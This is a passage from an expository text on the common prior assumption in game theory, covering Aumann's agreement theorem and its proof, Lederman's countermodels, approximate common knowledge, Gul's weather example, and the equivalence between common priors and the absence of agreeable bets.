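The absence of mistakes does not guarantee a common prior either. In one of Lipman's examples, neither of two players can tell two states apart. One player gives the first state probability 2/3, and the other gives it 1/3. Both give both states positive probability, so neither can be certain of anything false. But each has only one possible prior, and the two priors differ. Lipman calls the absence of mistakes *nondelusion* and keeps it out of the common prior assumption because it concerns how beliefs relate to the world, while the assumption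 concerns how different agents' beliefs relate to one another.

When both assumptions hold and there are countably many states, the component, universal and cell versions coincide. If no player is mistaken at any state, each posterior gives positive probability to every state in its cell. A common prior that gives a component positive probability must give some state in it positive probability. Every cell containing that state then has positive prior probability, so the posterior there is the prior conditioned on the cell. Since the posterior is positive throughout the cell, the prior must be as well. Repeating this argument from cell to cell eventually covers the component, so every state has positive prior probability. An author who assumes such a prior from the start need not choose among the versions but, as Fukuda warned, also rules out mistaken beliefs.

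### Consistency at the actual state

Bonanno and Nehring ask a narrower question. One state is the actual one, and the others serve only to describe what the players believe and what they believe about one another. Whether the players' beliefs fit a common prior should then depend only on the actual state and on the states reachable from it by the steps used in the test for common belief. Their weakest condition, *Harsanyi quasi-consistency*, holds at a state ω if there is a distribution μ with two properties:

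- for every player and every state reachable from ω, if the player's cell at that state has positive probability under μ, the posterior there is μ conditioned on the cell, and
- μ gives the set of reachable states positive probability.

Quasi-consistency at one state neither implies the component version nor follows from it. In the three-state example where the players openly disagree at b, their beliefs are quasi-consistent at a, although the component {b, c} has no common prior. In the four-state example of Yang and Brandenburger, the component version holds, but the beliefs are not quasi-consistent at b. Only b and c are reachable from b, and no distribution over them fits one player certain of b and another certain of c.

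Bonanno and Nehring consider quasi-consistency too weak to support the usual results in game theory, because μ may give probability zero to every player's cell at the actual state. They show that this can happen even when nobody is mistaken at that state. Their example has three states, a, b and c, and a is the actual one. Player 1 has the cells {a} and {b, c}, and is certain of c in the second. Player 2 has the cells {a, b} and {c}, and gives both a and b positive probability in the first. The only common prior gives c probability one. At a, player 2 gives b positive probability, and at b, player 1 would be certain of c, so c is reachable from a and the beliefs are quasi-consistent at a. But the prior gives probability zero to both {a} and {a, b}, the cells that contain the actual state.

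*Harsanyi consistency* adds the requirement that μ give positive probability to every player's cell at the actual state. *Strong Harsanyi consistency* requires that μ give positive probability to the actual state itself. Bonanno and Nehring prove that strong consistency holds exactly when the beliefs are quasi-consistent, nobody is mistaken, and it is common belief that nobody is mistaken. The last condition fails in the example just given. Neither player is mistaken at a, but player 2 thinks the state may be b, where player 1 would be mistaken. In the spelling example, strong consistency fails at b because player 2 has the name wrong. Bonanno and Nehring therefore hold that strong consistency requires beliefs to conform to the facts as well as to be consistent, and they doubt that rationality alone could justify this further requirement. But strong consistency lets some standard theorems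 apply to a single actual state. For example, if the players commonly believe that they are all rational, strong consistency guarantees that their actions have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following private recommendations drawn from a shared distribution.

Each of these conditions can be required at every state of a finite structure. Quasi-consistency at every state is equivalent to a universal common prior, Harsanyi consistency at every state to a common prior that gives every cell positive probability, and strong consistency at every state to a common prior that gives every state positive probability. In each case, we can get the common prior by averaging the distributions that work at the separate states.

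Where a real lottery picks the state, the choice of version hardly matters, because the versions differ only over states that the lottery could never produce. Bonanno and Nehring note that if the players' posteriors come from conditioning the lottery's distribution, then with probability one the lottery picks a state where their beliefs are strongly consistent. If there was no lottery, the actual state can have probability zero under the common prior, like b in the spelling example.

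The versions for a whole structure are listed below from weakest to strongest, and each also rules out whatever the versions above it do.

| Version | What the common prior must give positive probability | Equivalent at the actual state only | What it newly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior alone (Samet; Halpern and Kets in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*) | Nothing in particular | None | Structures in which no belief-closed set has a common prior, but no formula |
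| Component version (Halpern; Halpern and Kets in 2012) | Every component | None | Commonly known disagreement about a probability |
| Universal common prior (Hellman and Pintér) | Every belief-closed set | Quasi-consistency | Commonly believed disagreement about a probability |
| Cell version, or full support (Lipman; Morris) | Every cell of every player | Harsanyi consistency | A player who is certain that another is certain of something false |
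| Strong consistency at every state (Bonanno and Nehring) | Every state | Strong Harsanyi consistency | A player who is certain of something false |

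## Why players with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

The component version is the weakest version of the common prior assumption that rules out commonly known disagreement about a probability. Suppose that two players have a common prior, and that at the actual state it is common knowledge that player 1 gives an event E probability q_1 and player 2 gives it probability q_2. Then q_1 = q_2 by Aumann's agreement theorem, even if the players have learned quite different things and neither has told the other what they learned.

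### The proof

Let ν be the common prior and M the component containing the actual state, and suppose each player has finitely or countably many cells in M.

1. A statement is common knowledge exactly when it is true throughout M. So player 1 gives E the probability q_1 at every state in M, and player 2 gives it q_2 at every state in M.
2. If a cell contains one state of M, its other states are one step away, so they are in M too. M is therefore a union of player 1's cells. It is also a union of player 2's cells, which may divide it up differently.
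3. Let C be one of player 1's cells in M. The prior generates player 1's posterior, so ν(E ∩ C) = q_1 × ν(C). If ν(C) is zero, both sides are zero.
4. Player 1's cells do not overlap and together make up M, so adding these equations for all of them gives ν(E ∩ M) = q_1 × ν(M).
5. The same steps for player 2 give ν(E ∩ M) = q_2 × ν(M).
6. The component has positive prior probability, so we can divide by ν(M). Both q_1 and q_2 equal ν(E | M).

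The common prior enters at line 5, where ν(E ∩ M) and ν(M) are the same numbers as in line 4 only because both players use the same ν. Everything before that concerns one player at a time. With separate priors ν_1 and ν_2, the same steps would give q_1 = ν_1(E | M) and q_2 = ν_2(E | M), so the players can openly disagree by exactly as much as their priors differ about E given M. The same adding-up works for expected values. The argument also assumes that E is the same set of states for both players, which may be false if they understand the same words differently.

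The theorem also holds for common belief, but then a smaller set than the component must have positive prior probability. According to the appendix of *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (2025), this is the set S of states where the two probabilities are common belief. At any state in S, each player is certain that the state is in S. The cells of player 1 that overlap S therefore contain no states outside S with positive prior probability, and summing over these cells gives ν(E ∩ S) = q_1 × ν(S). In the earlier four-state example of commonly believed disagreement, S is {b, c}, which has prior probability zero.

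### Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough

In the card example, suppose the card is α. The players share the dealer's prior and know each other's probabilities for red, but player 1's is 1/2 and player 2's is 1/3. The proof fails at line 1 because player 2's probability is not common knowledge. Player 2's average posterior over the component is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which matches player 1's. A common prior always makes these averages equal, but an average is guaranteed to equal the actual posterior only if the posterior is the same throughout the component.

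If the players take turns announcing their probabilities, the disagreement disappears. Player 1 says "1/2", from which player 2 learns nothing, because player 1 would say this whatever the card. Player 2 says "1/3", so player 1 learns that the card is not δ. If the card were γ, player 1 would now know it and would next say "0". But player 1 says "1/2" again, so player 2 learns that the card is α or β and moves to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges bring players with a common prior to the same probability.

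Players can agree without having learned everything the other knows. Suppose that player 1 learns whether the card is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}, as before, and player 2 learns whether it is in {α, γ} or {β, δ}. Each cell contains exactly one red card, so it is common knowledge that both players give red a probability of 1/2, and announcing these probabilities changes neither player's beliefs. Yet if they shared their information, they would know the card. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* also notes that the probability players agree on can differ from the one they would reach by pooling what they know.

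### Four assumptions behind the verbal theorem

Aumann also stated the theorem in words: people with the same prior, whose posteriors for an event are common knowledge, have equal posteriors. Economists and philosophers have used this sentence in an argument against common priors. Experienced scientists who have debated a theory for decades know one another's opinions perfectly well and still disagree, without any obvious failure of reason. If the sentence is true, such people cannot share a prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), replies that the sentence is false, because the proof needs four further assumptions about what is common knowledge:

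- which distribution the shared prior is,
- that each player updates it by conditioning,
- that players who know something know that they know it, and
- that players update only on truths.

Lederman's models have finitely many states, one of which is the actual state, and a player's prior may vary from state to state. At the actual state of each countermodel, the players share a prior, condition it on their information, and have only true and fully introspective information. One of these four assumptions fails at some other state, which the players cannot rule out at some level of their beliefs about beliefs. Ordinary models do not allow this, because they impose the same conditions at every state, and whatever is true at every state is common knowledge.

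### Not knowing which prior the players share

In one of these countermodels, the states are the numbers 1 to 6, like the faces of a die. The players are Evens and Odds. Evens always has the uniform prior, which gives each number a probability of 1/6. Odds has the same prior if the number is 1, 2 or 3. If it is 4, 5 or 6, Odds has a prior that gives 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9.

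| Player | Cell | Probabilities within the cell | Probability that the number is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evens | {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6} | 1/2 each | 1/2 |
| Odds | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 each | 1/3 |
| Odds | {4, 5, 6} | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/3 |

Whatever the number is, Evens gives "even" a probability of 1/2 and Odds gives it 1/3, so both probabilities are common knowledge. If the number is 1, the players also have the same prior and have conditioned it correctly. But Odds cannot rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Evens would think that it might be 4 and that Odds might have the other prior.

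This example does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because the structure has no common prior as Halpern and Kets define it. No single distribution generates all the posteriors in the table. Evens's posteriors require 3 and 4 to be equally probable, and likewise 5 and 6. Odds's posteriors require 4 and 6 to be equally probable but 5 to be four times as probable as either. Together, these conditions force all six probabilities to be zero. Lederman argues that two people can share a prior, in the ordinary sense, without there being one prior for the whole model.

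Common knowledge that the players share a prior does not guarantee agreement unless it is also common knowledge which prior they share. Lederman shows this with a seven-state example, but four cards are enough. Suppose player 1 learns whether the card is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}, player 2 learns whether it is in {α, γ} or {β, δ}, and their shared prior depends on the card as follows.

| Card | Shared prior for α, β, γ, δ | Player 1's probability of red | Player 2's probability of red |
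|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2/8, 1/8, 4/8, 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| β | 4/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| γ | 1/8, 1/8, 2/8, 4/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| δ | 1/8, 4/8, 1/8, 2/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

At α, for instance, player 1 conditions on {α, β} and gets 2/8 ÷ 3/8 = 2/3 for red, while player 2 conditions on {α, γ} and gets 2/8 ÷ 6/8 = 1/3. Both players use the same prior at every state, so it is common knowledge that they share a prior. Their different probabilities are also common knowledge. Neither player knows which of the four priors they share, but in larger examples they can know more about it. Lederman notes that everyone can know the prior, know that everyone knows it, and so on for any finite number of steps, and still openly disagree.

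The usual reason for assuming common priors, which Aumann gave, is that people's probabilities should differ only if their information does. Lederman observes that this supports a claim about which prior rational people use, but gives no reason to think they know which prior that is. A defender of the assumption could reply that if only one prior is rational, ideally rational people would find it by reflection alone. Lederman answers that which prior is rational may depend on the laws of physics, which nobody can discover by reflection, and that rational people may be unsure even of things reflection could settle, such as an unproved conjecture in arithmetic. These doubts matter little when the prior describes a real lottery, such as the dealer's draw, because the players can learn the odds, but they matter more when the prior stands for what it is reasonable to believe before seeing any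 evidence.

### Not knowing how others update

Lederman's example for the assumption about conditioning has six equally likely states and a prior that everybody knows. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Diotima learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}, and conditions correctly in the first case. In the second, Diotima gives state 6 a probability of 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each, although conditioning would give each of the four 1/4. Arnheim therefore always gives the event {1, 6} a probability of 1/3, and Diotima always gives it 1/2. They openly disagree even when the state is 1 and both have conditioned correctly.

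If Diotima had been reliable in the second cell, her probability there would have been 1/4. Arnheim, who cannot tell state 1 from state 3, would not have known her probability. The open disagreement depends on a mistake that Diotima would make only in other states. Lederman concedes that assuming common knowledge that the players condition is easier to defend than the assumption about the prior. If conditioning is part of being rational and the players' rationality is common knowledge, then it is common knowledge that they condition. The example refutes the verbal theorem as Aumann worded it, but not a version that adds common knowledge of rationality.

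### Knowing without knowing that one knows

In the countermodel for introspection, an experimenter picks one of six rectangles, A to F, at random and shows it from a distance to Clarisse, who cannot notice differences of less than 0.6 centimetres in height or width.

| Rectangle | Size in centimetres | Rectangles that Clarisse cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 10 | A, C |
| B | 10 × 11 | B, C |
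| C | 10.5 × 10.5 | A, B, C, D |
| D | 11 × 10.5 | C, D, E, F |
| E | 11.5 × 10 | D, E |
| F | 11.5 × 11 | D, F |

If the rectangle is A, Clarisse knows that it is not D. But she cannot rule out C, and if it were C, she could not rule out D. So she knows that it is not D without knowing that she knows it. Half of every set in the last column consists of rectangles from A, B, E and F, so Clarisse always gives probability 1/2 to the event that the rectangle is one of these four. Walter, who sees nothing, always gives it 4/6. Line 4 of the proof fails here because Clarisse's information sets overlap. C and D each appear in four of the six sets and the other rectangles in only two, so summing over the sets counts C and D too often.

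Lederman then adds two more equally likely outcomes, in which the experimenter shows A or C together with a card saying that it is one of those two. Clarisse's information in these outcomes is fully introspective. She still gives the event probability 1/2, and Walter now gives it 5/8. If one of these outcomes occurs, the players disagree only because Walter cannot exclude the other six. Whether people always know what they know is disputed in philosophy, and Walter may reasonably regard it as a question for psychologists.

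The theorem requires less introspection than partitions provide. Lederman proves it for finite models in which players know only truths and know what they know, but may fail to know what they do not know. An example is the player who hears an alarm but concludes nothing from silence, with information sets {alarm} and {alarm, silence}. If a player gives E the same probability conditional on a set and on a larger set containing it, E must also have that probability conditional on the remainder, so we can subtract the smaller set and continue adding.

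Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* turns this into a general condition, local balancedness. It applies to every set S such that the player is certain the state is in S whenever it is. The condition requires that each information set the player could have in S can be given a positive or negative weight, so that the weights of the sets containing any given state add up to one if the state is in S and to zero if it is not. Multiplying the equations of line 3 by these weights and adding them gives line 4 again. A 1989 theorem of Geanakoplos also allowed weights on information sets that the player could have only outside S, and the paper refutes it with a five-state example. Player 1 has the information set {1, 2} at states 1 and 2 and {2, 3} at state 3, while player 2 has {1, 2, 3} at all three. If the states are equally likely, player 1 always gives the event {1,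 3} a probability of 1/2 and player 2 gives it 2/3. No weights on player 1's information sets satisfy the condition when S is {1, 2, 3}, because {1, 2} is the only one containing state 1 and {2, 3} the only one containing state 3, so each needs a weight of one, which gives state 2 a total of two.

### Allowing that others may be mistaken

Lederman's last assumption is that it is common knowledge that players update only on truths. Without it, players can agree to disagree. Suppose there are two states, a and b, each with a shared prior of 1/2, and two players, Yes and Maybe. Yes comes to believe that the state is b whether or not it is, and Maybe learns nothing. Yes then assigns probability 0 to a, while Maybe assigns it 1/2, and these probabilities are common belief. If the state is b, neither player believes anything false. They disagree because Maybe thinks that Yes may be mistaken, and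 Lederman considers this the most intuitive explanation of how reasonable people can openly disagree.

Whether the players in the example have a common prior depends on what a player is supposed to condition on. Yes has the same beliefs in both states, so in Halpern and Kets's terms Yes has the single cell {a, b}, and the only prior that could generate Yes's beliefs gives b probability one. Maybe's only prior gives b probability 1/2, so the two have no common prior. Bonanno and Nehring's definition has the same consequence. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* objects that people should condition on what they believe, not on the fact that they believe it. Under the definition it criticises, any state where somebody is certain of something false must have prior probability zero, so assuming a common prior brings back the assumption that whatever players are certain of is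 true, which the model was meant to drop.

The money pump described earlier is an objection to Lederman's reading, because it works on Yes. Before learning anything, Yes values at 1/2 a ticket that pays 1 in state b, and would sell it for 0.6. Afterwards Yes values it at 1 in either state and would buy it back for 0.9, a certain loss of 0.3. The philosopher John Collins similarly argued that no rational person could give positive prior probability to a state in which they know they would believe something false. Lederman answers that people need to match their present probabilities to their expected future ones only if they are sure that what they learn will be true. That fairly describes how people regard their own fallibility, but it gives up the idea, which line 4 relies on, that the prior is an average of the posteriors.

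### Agreement from conditional probabilities

The countermodels depend on what players would believe in other states, so one can try to start from such conditional beliefs instead of an overall prior. Yang and Brandenburger do this for two players and finitely many states. Each player has a family of conditioning events, which are things the player might learn, and a probability distribution for each of them. The distribution for an event G gives G probability one. The distributions must also obey a chain rule: if E lies inside F and F lies inside G, the probability of E given G is the probability of F given G times the probability of E given F. Unions and nonempty intersections of conditioning events must also be conditioning events, and every state must belong to at least one. A player's information at a state is the smallest conditioning event that contains it. These smallest events need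 not form a partition, because one may lie inside another.

Their theorem has three conditions.

- *Certainty reflection*: a player who gives an event probability q is certain of doing so.
- *1-closedness*: if a player is certain of part of a conditioning event when given that event, the part is a conditioning event too.
- *Local consistency* at the actual state: let H be the smallest event that contains the actual state and is a conditioning event for both players. Given H, the players have the same probabilities.

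If these conditions hold, and it is common belief at the actual state that the players give E the probabilities q_1 and q_2, then q_1 = q_2. The first two conditions ensure that H contains only states where the two probabilities are common belief. Player 1's information sets make up H, and any overlap between them is also a conditioning event on which E has probability q_1. We can therefore add the sets and subtract the overlaps to show that E has probability q_1 given H. The same argument for player 2 shows that E has probability q_2 given H, so q_1 = q_2 by local consistency. If the probabilities are common knowledge rather than common belief, local consistency alone is enough.

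The four-state example from the last section, in which player 1 is certain of b on learning {b, c} and player 2 is certain of c on learning {a, b, c}, satisfies the first and third conditions but is not 1-closed. Yang and Brandenburger show how to fix this by adding to each player's family every event of which that player is certain. The event {b, c} then belongs to both families, and given that event, player 1 is certain of b and player 2 is certain of c. Local consistency therefore fails, which could not be seen with the coarser families.

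In an example where the theorem applies, player 1 starts out certain that the state is a or b, and player 2 that it is c or d, with both players treating their two states as equally likely. Player 1 may learn {a, b}, {c} or {d}, and player 2 may learn {a, b} or {c, d}. Given {a, b}, both consider a and b equally likely, so at either state it is common belief that each player gives state a probability 1/2. The theorem does without a common prior in the sense that the players' starting distributions, as here, can cover no state in common. Yet the uniform distribution over the four states generates all these posteriors, so the players do have a common prior on Halpern and Kets's definition. More generally, by the chain rule, the players' shared distribution given H is a common prior for the part of the model inside H. The theorem therefore replaces a common prior for the whole model with one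 for the neighbourhood of the actual state.

Dropping partitions also adds only modest generality. Yang and Brandenburger prove that in a 1-closed family, certainty reflection holds exactly when, for any information set that lies strictly inside another, the player given the larger set is certain of the smaller. So the information sets form a partition except for events of probability zero. Yang and Brandenburger do not know whether the agreement theorem needs certainty reflection, and they leave the case of infinitely many states open.

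### Approximate common knowledge

People seldom have exact common knowledge of each other's probabilities, so it matters whether players who fall slightly short of it can disagree widely. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, and later Zvika Neeman, answered this for *common p-belief*. A player p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief at a state if the state belongs to some set Z such that, everywhere in Z, every player p-believes both Z and the event. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) states the resulting theorem that if players with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event E, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

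To see why, let S be the set of states where the posteriors are common p-belief, and let N be the union of the cells in which player 1 p-believes S. Player 1's posterior is q_1 throughout N, so q_1 = ν(E | N), and S makes up at least a fraction p of N. Write t for ν(E | S). If E never happens in the rest of N, q_1 can be as low as p × t, and if E always happens there, q_1 can be as high as p × t + (1 − p). Player 2's posterior lies between the same two numbers, because S is the same for both players and their common prior gives them the same t.

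When the card is α, the posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3 are common 2/3-belief. We can take Z to be {α, β}, which player 1 believes with probability one and player 2 with probability 2/3. The theorem then allows the posteriors to differ by up to 1/3, and they differ by 1/6.

Pacuit and Yang ask which properties of probability this result needs. They keep the partitions and the common prior but replace probabilities with plausibility values. The set of values has a lowest and a highest member, but some pairs of values may be unranked. The values must allow a form of addition, and if a player's plausibility for E lies within certain bounds given each of several disjoint events, it must also lie within those bounds given their union. They prove two versions of the theorem, in which "minus" means undoing this addition.

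- In one, values can also be multiplied so that a chain rule holds, addition does not depend on grouping, and players can condition on any overlap that has more than the lowest plausibility. If the posteriors are common d-belief, their difference, where it exists, is at most the top value minus the product of the top value and d.
- The other needs no multiplication, but it requires that certain plausibilities be comparable. If one conditioning event makes something in its overlap with another at least as plausible as the other does, and more than minimally plausible, it must do the same for everything in the overlap. Any two players' plausibilities for an event, given that they d-believe it, must also be rankable. The difference is then at most the top value minus d.

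With ordinary probabilities, both bounds reduce to 1 − p. The bounds rely on a requirement that if two events make each other highly plausible, the two events also give similar plausibility to everything else.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the shortfall with two numbers and allow any probability space, including those with uncountably many states. An event A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B of positive probability if two things hold. Each player's information must settle some event that differs from B by at most δ times the probability of B, and the part of B outside A must have at most ε times the probability of B. If it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge that the posteriors are q_1 and q_2, and 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1, then

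|q_1 − q_2| ≤ (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ).

In the card example we can let B be the whole state space, which both players can always recognise, so δ = 0. The posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3 except at the fourth card, so ε = 1/4. The bound is then 1/4, a little closer to the true gap of 1/6 than the bound from common p-belief. Choosing B = {α, β, γ} instead gives δ = 1/3, ε = 0 and a worse bound of 1/2.

When there is a continuum of states, each exact value of a posterior often has probability zero, so Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider posteriors known only to lie in some interval. If it is common knowledge that player 1's probability of E lies in one interval and player 2's in another, the intervals must overlap, because ν(E | B) lies in both.

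They also extend the exchange of announcements to a noisy channel. Two players repeatedly tell each other their current expectation of a quantity X, and each message carries a random error with variance at most ε. After unlimited rounds, the expected squared difference between their expectations is at most 2√(ε × Var(X)), where Var(X) is the variance of X under the common prior. This bound holds whatever the shape of the noise distribution, but it is weak for noise of ordinary size. If X is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its variance is at most 1/4. An error variance of 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1 in each message, then gives a bound of 0.1 on the expected squared difference, so the players' final probabilities can still typically differ by about 0.3.

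## Testing beliefs for a common prior

By Aumann's theorem, players who openly disagree about the probability of an event have no common prior. Testing for such disagreement can miss cases, because players can lack a common prior without openly disagreeing about the probability of any event. With finitely many states, we can always tell whether players have a common prior by looking at their expectations of other quantities, such as the payoff of a bet.

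### Gul's example

Bonanno and Nehring discuss an example by the economist Faruk Gul in which two people have beliefs about the weather. Player 1 knows whether it is raining. Player 2 gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5, and player 1 considers these two probabilities equally likely whatever the weather. All of this is common knowledge. The example needs four states.

| State | Weather | Player 1's cell | Player 1's probability for the state | Player 2's cell | Player 2's probability for the state |
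|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | Rain | {τ, β} | 0.5 | {τ, γ} | 0.4 |
| β | Rain | {τ, β} | 0.5 | {β, δ} | 0.5 |
| γ | Dry | {γ, δ} | 0.5 | {τ, γ} | 0.6 |
| δ | Dry | {γ, δ} | 0.5 | {β, δ} | 0.5 |

Each cell fixes the ratio between the prior probabilities of its two states. Player 1's cell {τ, β} requires β to be as probable as τ, player 2's cell {β, δ} requires δ to be as probable as β, and player 1's cell {γ, δ} requires γ to be as probable as δ. Together these require γ to be as probable as τ, but player 2's cell {τ, γ} requires γ to be 1.5 times as probable as τ. All four requirements hold only if every state has probability zero, so there is no common prior.

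Aumann's theorem does not reveal this. Player 2's probability of an event can be common knowledge only if it is the same in both of player 2's cells. It is 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1 in {τ, γ} and 0, 0.5 or 1 in {β, δ}, so it can match only at 0 and 1. The only events to which both players give a commonly known probability are therefore the impossible event and the certain one, and the players agree about those.

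### Ratios along a path

The contradiction in Gul's example appears when we multiply ratios of probabilities around a cycle of states. For each move between two states in the same player's cell, we divide that player's probability for the new state by the probability for the old one. For the cycle from τ to β, δ, γ and back to τ, the ratios are 1, 1, 1 and 0.4/0.6, so their product is 2/3. If there were a common prior with positive probabilities, each ratio would equal the ratio of the two states' prior probabilities, and these would cancel around the cycle to give 1. Rodrigues-Neto (2009), in *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, proved that posteriors are consistent with a common prior exactly when the product is 1 for every cycle.

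Hellman and Samet use a version of this condition for structures with one component in which every posterior gives positive probability to every state in its cell. A common prior then exists exactly when any two paths between the same two states have the same product of ratios. To construct the prior, we give some starting state weight 1 and every other state the product of the ratios along a path to it. These weights have the right ratios within every cell, and dividing them by their total gives a probability distribution. The common prior is unique because any other would need the same ratios.

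### Disagreement in expectation

The players in Gul's example openly disagree about an expected value, although they do not openly disagree about any probability. Bonanno and Nehring consider a quantity Y that equals 0 at τ, 0.22 at β, 0.20 at γ and 0.02 at δ. Player 1 expects (0 + 0.22)/2 = 0.11 if it is raining and (0.20 + 0.02)/2 = 0.11 if it is dry. Player 2 expects 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 in one cell and (0.22 + 0.02)/2 = 0.12 in the other. Each player's expectation is the same at every state, so both expectations are common knowledge. If the players announced them in turn, neither would learn anything, and they could go on disagreeing forever.

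Suppose player 1 sells player 2 a ticket that pays Y, at a price of 0.115. Each player then expects to gain 0.005 in every state. Multiplying the stakes by 200 gives a bet in whole numbers.

| State | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 23 | −23 |
| β | −21 | 21 |
| γ | −17 | 17 |
| δ | 19 | −19 |

Each player now expects to gain 1 in every state. In the cell {τ, γ}, for instance, player 2 expects 0.6 × 17 − 0.4 × 23 = 1.

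The players could arrange this bet without anyone else observing player 2's beliefs. Player 2 would choose between betting against rain, to win 17 or lose 23, and betting on rain, to win 21 or lose 19. If player 2 gives rain a probability of 0.4, betting against it has an expected gain of 1 and betting on it an expected loss of 3. At a probability of 0.5, the two expectations are swapped, so player 2 will choose the side specified in the table. Player 1 must agree to the bet before hearing the choice, because player 1 knows the weather and would refuse to bet against a correct choice.

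We can find the payoffs by following a loss around the cycle. Player 2 loses 23 at τ and needs at least 23 × 0.4/0.6, or about 15.3, at γ to break even in that cell. Player 1 pays this amount at γ and needs the same at δ. Player 2 then needs the same at β, and player 1 needs the same at τ. But player 1 receives 23 at τ, which leaves about 7.7 to divide as gains. If the ratios around the cycle had multiplied to 1, nothing would have been left. In *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, Hellman (2012) gives a general proof for finite structures that constructs such bets explicitly.

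A third person with no beliefs about the weather could profit from the disagreement by buying the ticket from player 1 for 0.112 and selling it to player 2 for 0.118. Each player would expect to gain 0.002, but together they would lose 0.006 for certain. Unlike the earlier money pump, which relied on an inconsistency between one player's beliefs before and after learning something, this one relies on an inconsistency between two players' beliefs.

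### Without a common prior, there is always a bet

A *bet* assigns each player a payoff in each state, and the payoffs in any one state sum to zero. It is *agreeable* if, in every state, every player expects a gain. We assume the players care only about their expected payoffs. If there are finitely many states, the players have a common prior exactly when there is no agreeable bet.

To prove this for two players, let f(ω) be player 1's payoff in state ω, so that player 2's is −f(ω).

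1. Suppose that there is a common prior ν. The expected value of f under ν is the average of player 1's expectations, weighted by the prior probabilities of player 1's cells. If the bet is agreeable, these expectations are all positive, so the average is positive. The same value is also the average of player 2's expectations of f, which are all negative if the bet is agreeable. Since the value cannot be both positive and negative, no bet is agreeable.
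2. Suppose that there is no common prior. The players' prior sets, P_1 and P_2, then have no point in common. Each set consists of all mixtures of finitely many posteriors, so it is convex, closed and bounded. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are a function g on the states and a number c such that the expected value of g is above c under every distribution in P_1 and below c under every distribution in P_2.
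3. Let f(ω) = g(ω) − c. Because probabilities sum to one, this lowers every expected value by c. The expected value of f is therefore positive throughout P_1 and negative throughout P_2. The posteriors belong to these sets, so player 1 always expects a gain from f and player 2 always expects a gain from −f.

Samet supplied the second half of this proof. In Gul's example, we can take g to be −Y and c to be −0.115, so f is 0.115 − Y, player 1's payoff from selling the ticket. The distributions over four states form a tetrahedron in which each corner represents certainty of one state, and each player's prior set is a line segment inside it. If player 2 had always given rain a probability of 0.5, the two segments would cross at the centre of the tetrahedron. Because player 2 gives rain a probability of 0.4 in one cell, the segments don't touch, and the bet defines a plane between them.

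Here a common prior means a single distribution in every player's prior set, with no condition on which states have positive probability. To test stronger versions of the assumption, we have to look for bets on parts of the structure. In the earlier example where player 1 is certain of b and player 2 is certain of c, there is no agreeable bet on the whole structure, because at state d both players are certain of d and one player's gain there is the other's loss. But on b and c alone, player 2 can promise to pay one unit at b in return for one unit at c, and both expect to gain. By Hellman and Pintér's result on belief-closed sets, a universal common prior exists exactly when no belief-closed set, taken by itself, has an agreeable bet.

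Several people discovered the theorem independently. James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos had shown in 1983 that players with a common prior will not bet. Morris (1994) published a converse in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, for the slightly different kind of bet described below. According to Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, the result dates from a 1991 doctoral thesis and went into an appendix of the 1994 paper because it seemed too straightforward to emphasise. Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly proved it in 1990 while studying games in which an outsider cannot exploit the players. Feinberg (2000) discovered it too, in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, and used it to express the common prior assumption without mentioning states. This formulation is the starting point for writing the assumption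 as a logical axiom. Feinberg also showed that the converse can fail when there are infinitely many states.

### Agreement about everything that is commonly believed

The theorem describes a common prior in terms of betting, but Bonanno and Nehring wanted to describe it as a kind of agreement. Gul had questioned whether a prior means anything if there was never a time before the players received their information, and agreement concerns only their current beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring define a *belief index* as any function that assigns a value to each probability distribution. The value can be a number, such as the probability of rain or the expectation of Y, or something else, such as the set of best actions for someone with those probabilities.

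The index must be *proper*, which means that if two distributions have the same value, so does every mixture of them. To see why, suppose player 2 knows which of two states is true, while player 1 gives each probability 1/2. Let the index measure how far a player's probabilities are from even, so that it is 0 for player 1 and 1 for player 2 in both states. The difference is common knowledge, but it shows only that player 2 is better informed. This index is not proper, because certainty of either state has value 1 but an even mixture of the two has value 0.

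*Comprehensive agreement* holds at a state if there is no proper index for which it is common belief that the two players have different values. Bonanno and Nehring prove that it holds exactly when the beliefs are quasi-consistent at that state, meaning that some common prior fits the beliefs at all the states reachable from it. In one half of the proof, if it is common belief that player 1's value is x_1, then every posterior of player 1 at the reachable states has that value, and properness implies that every mixture of those posteriors does too. The same holds for player 2 and x_2. If x_1 and x_2 differ, the two sets of mixtures have no distribution in common, because a distribution has only one value.

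For the other half, if there is no such common prior, we can find a bet by separating the two sets, as before. The index is 1 for distributions that give player 1's side of the bet a nonnegative expected payoff, and 0 for the rest. This index is proper, and it is common belief that the players' index values differ. So we can test for comprehensive agreement using only indices that represent a willingness to take one side of a bet.

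### Three players

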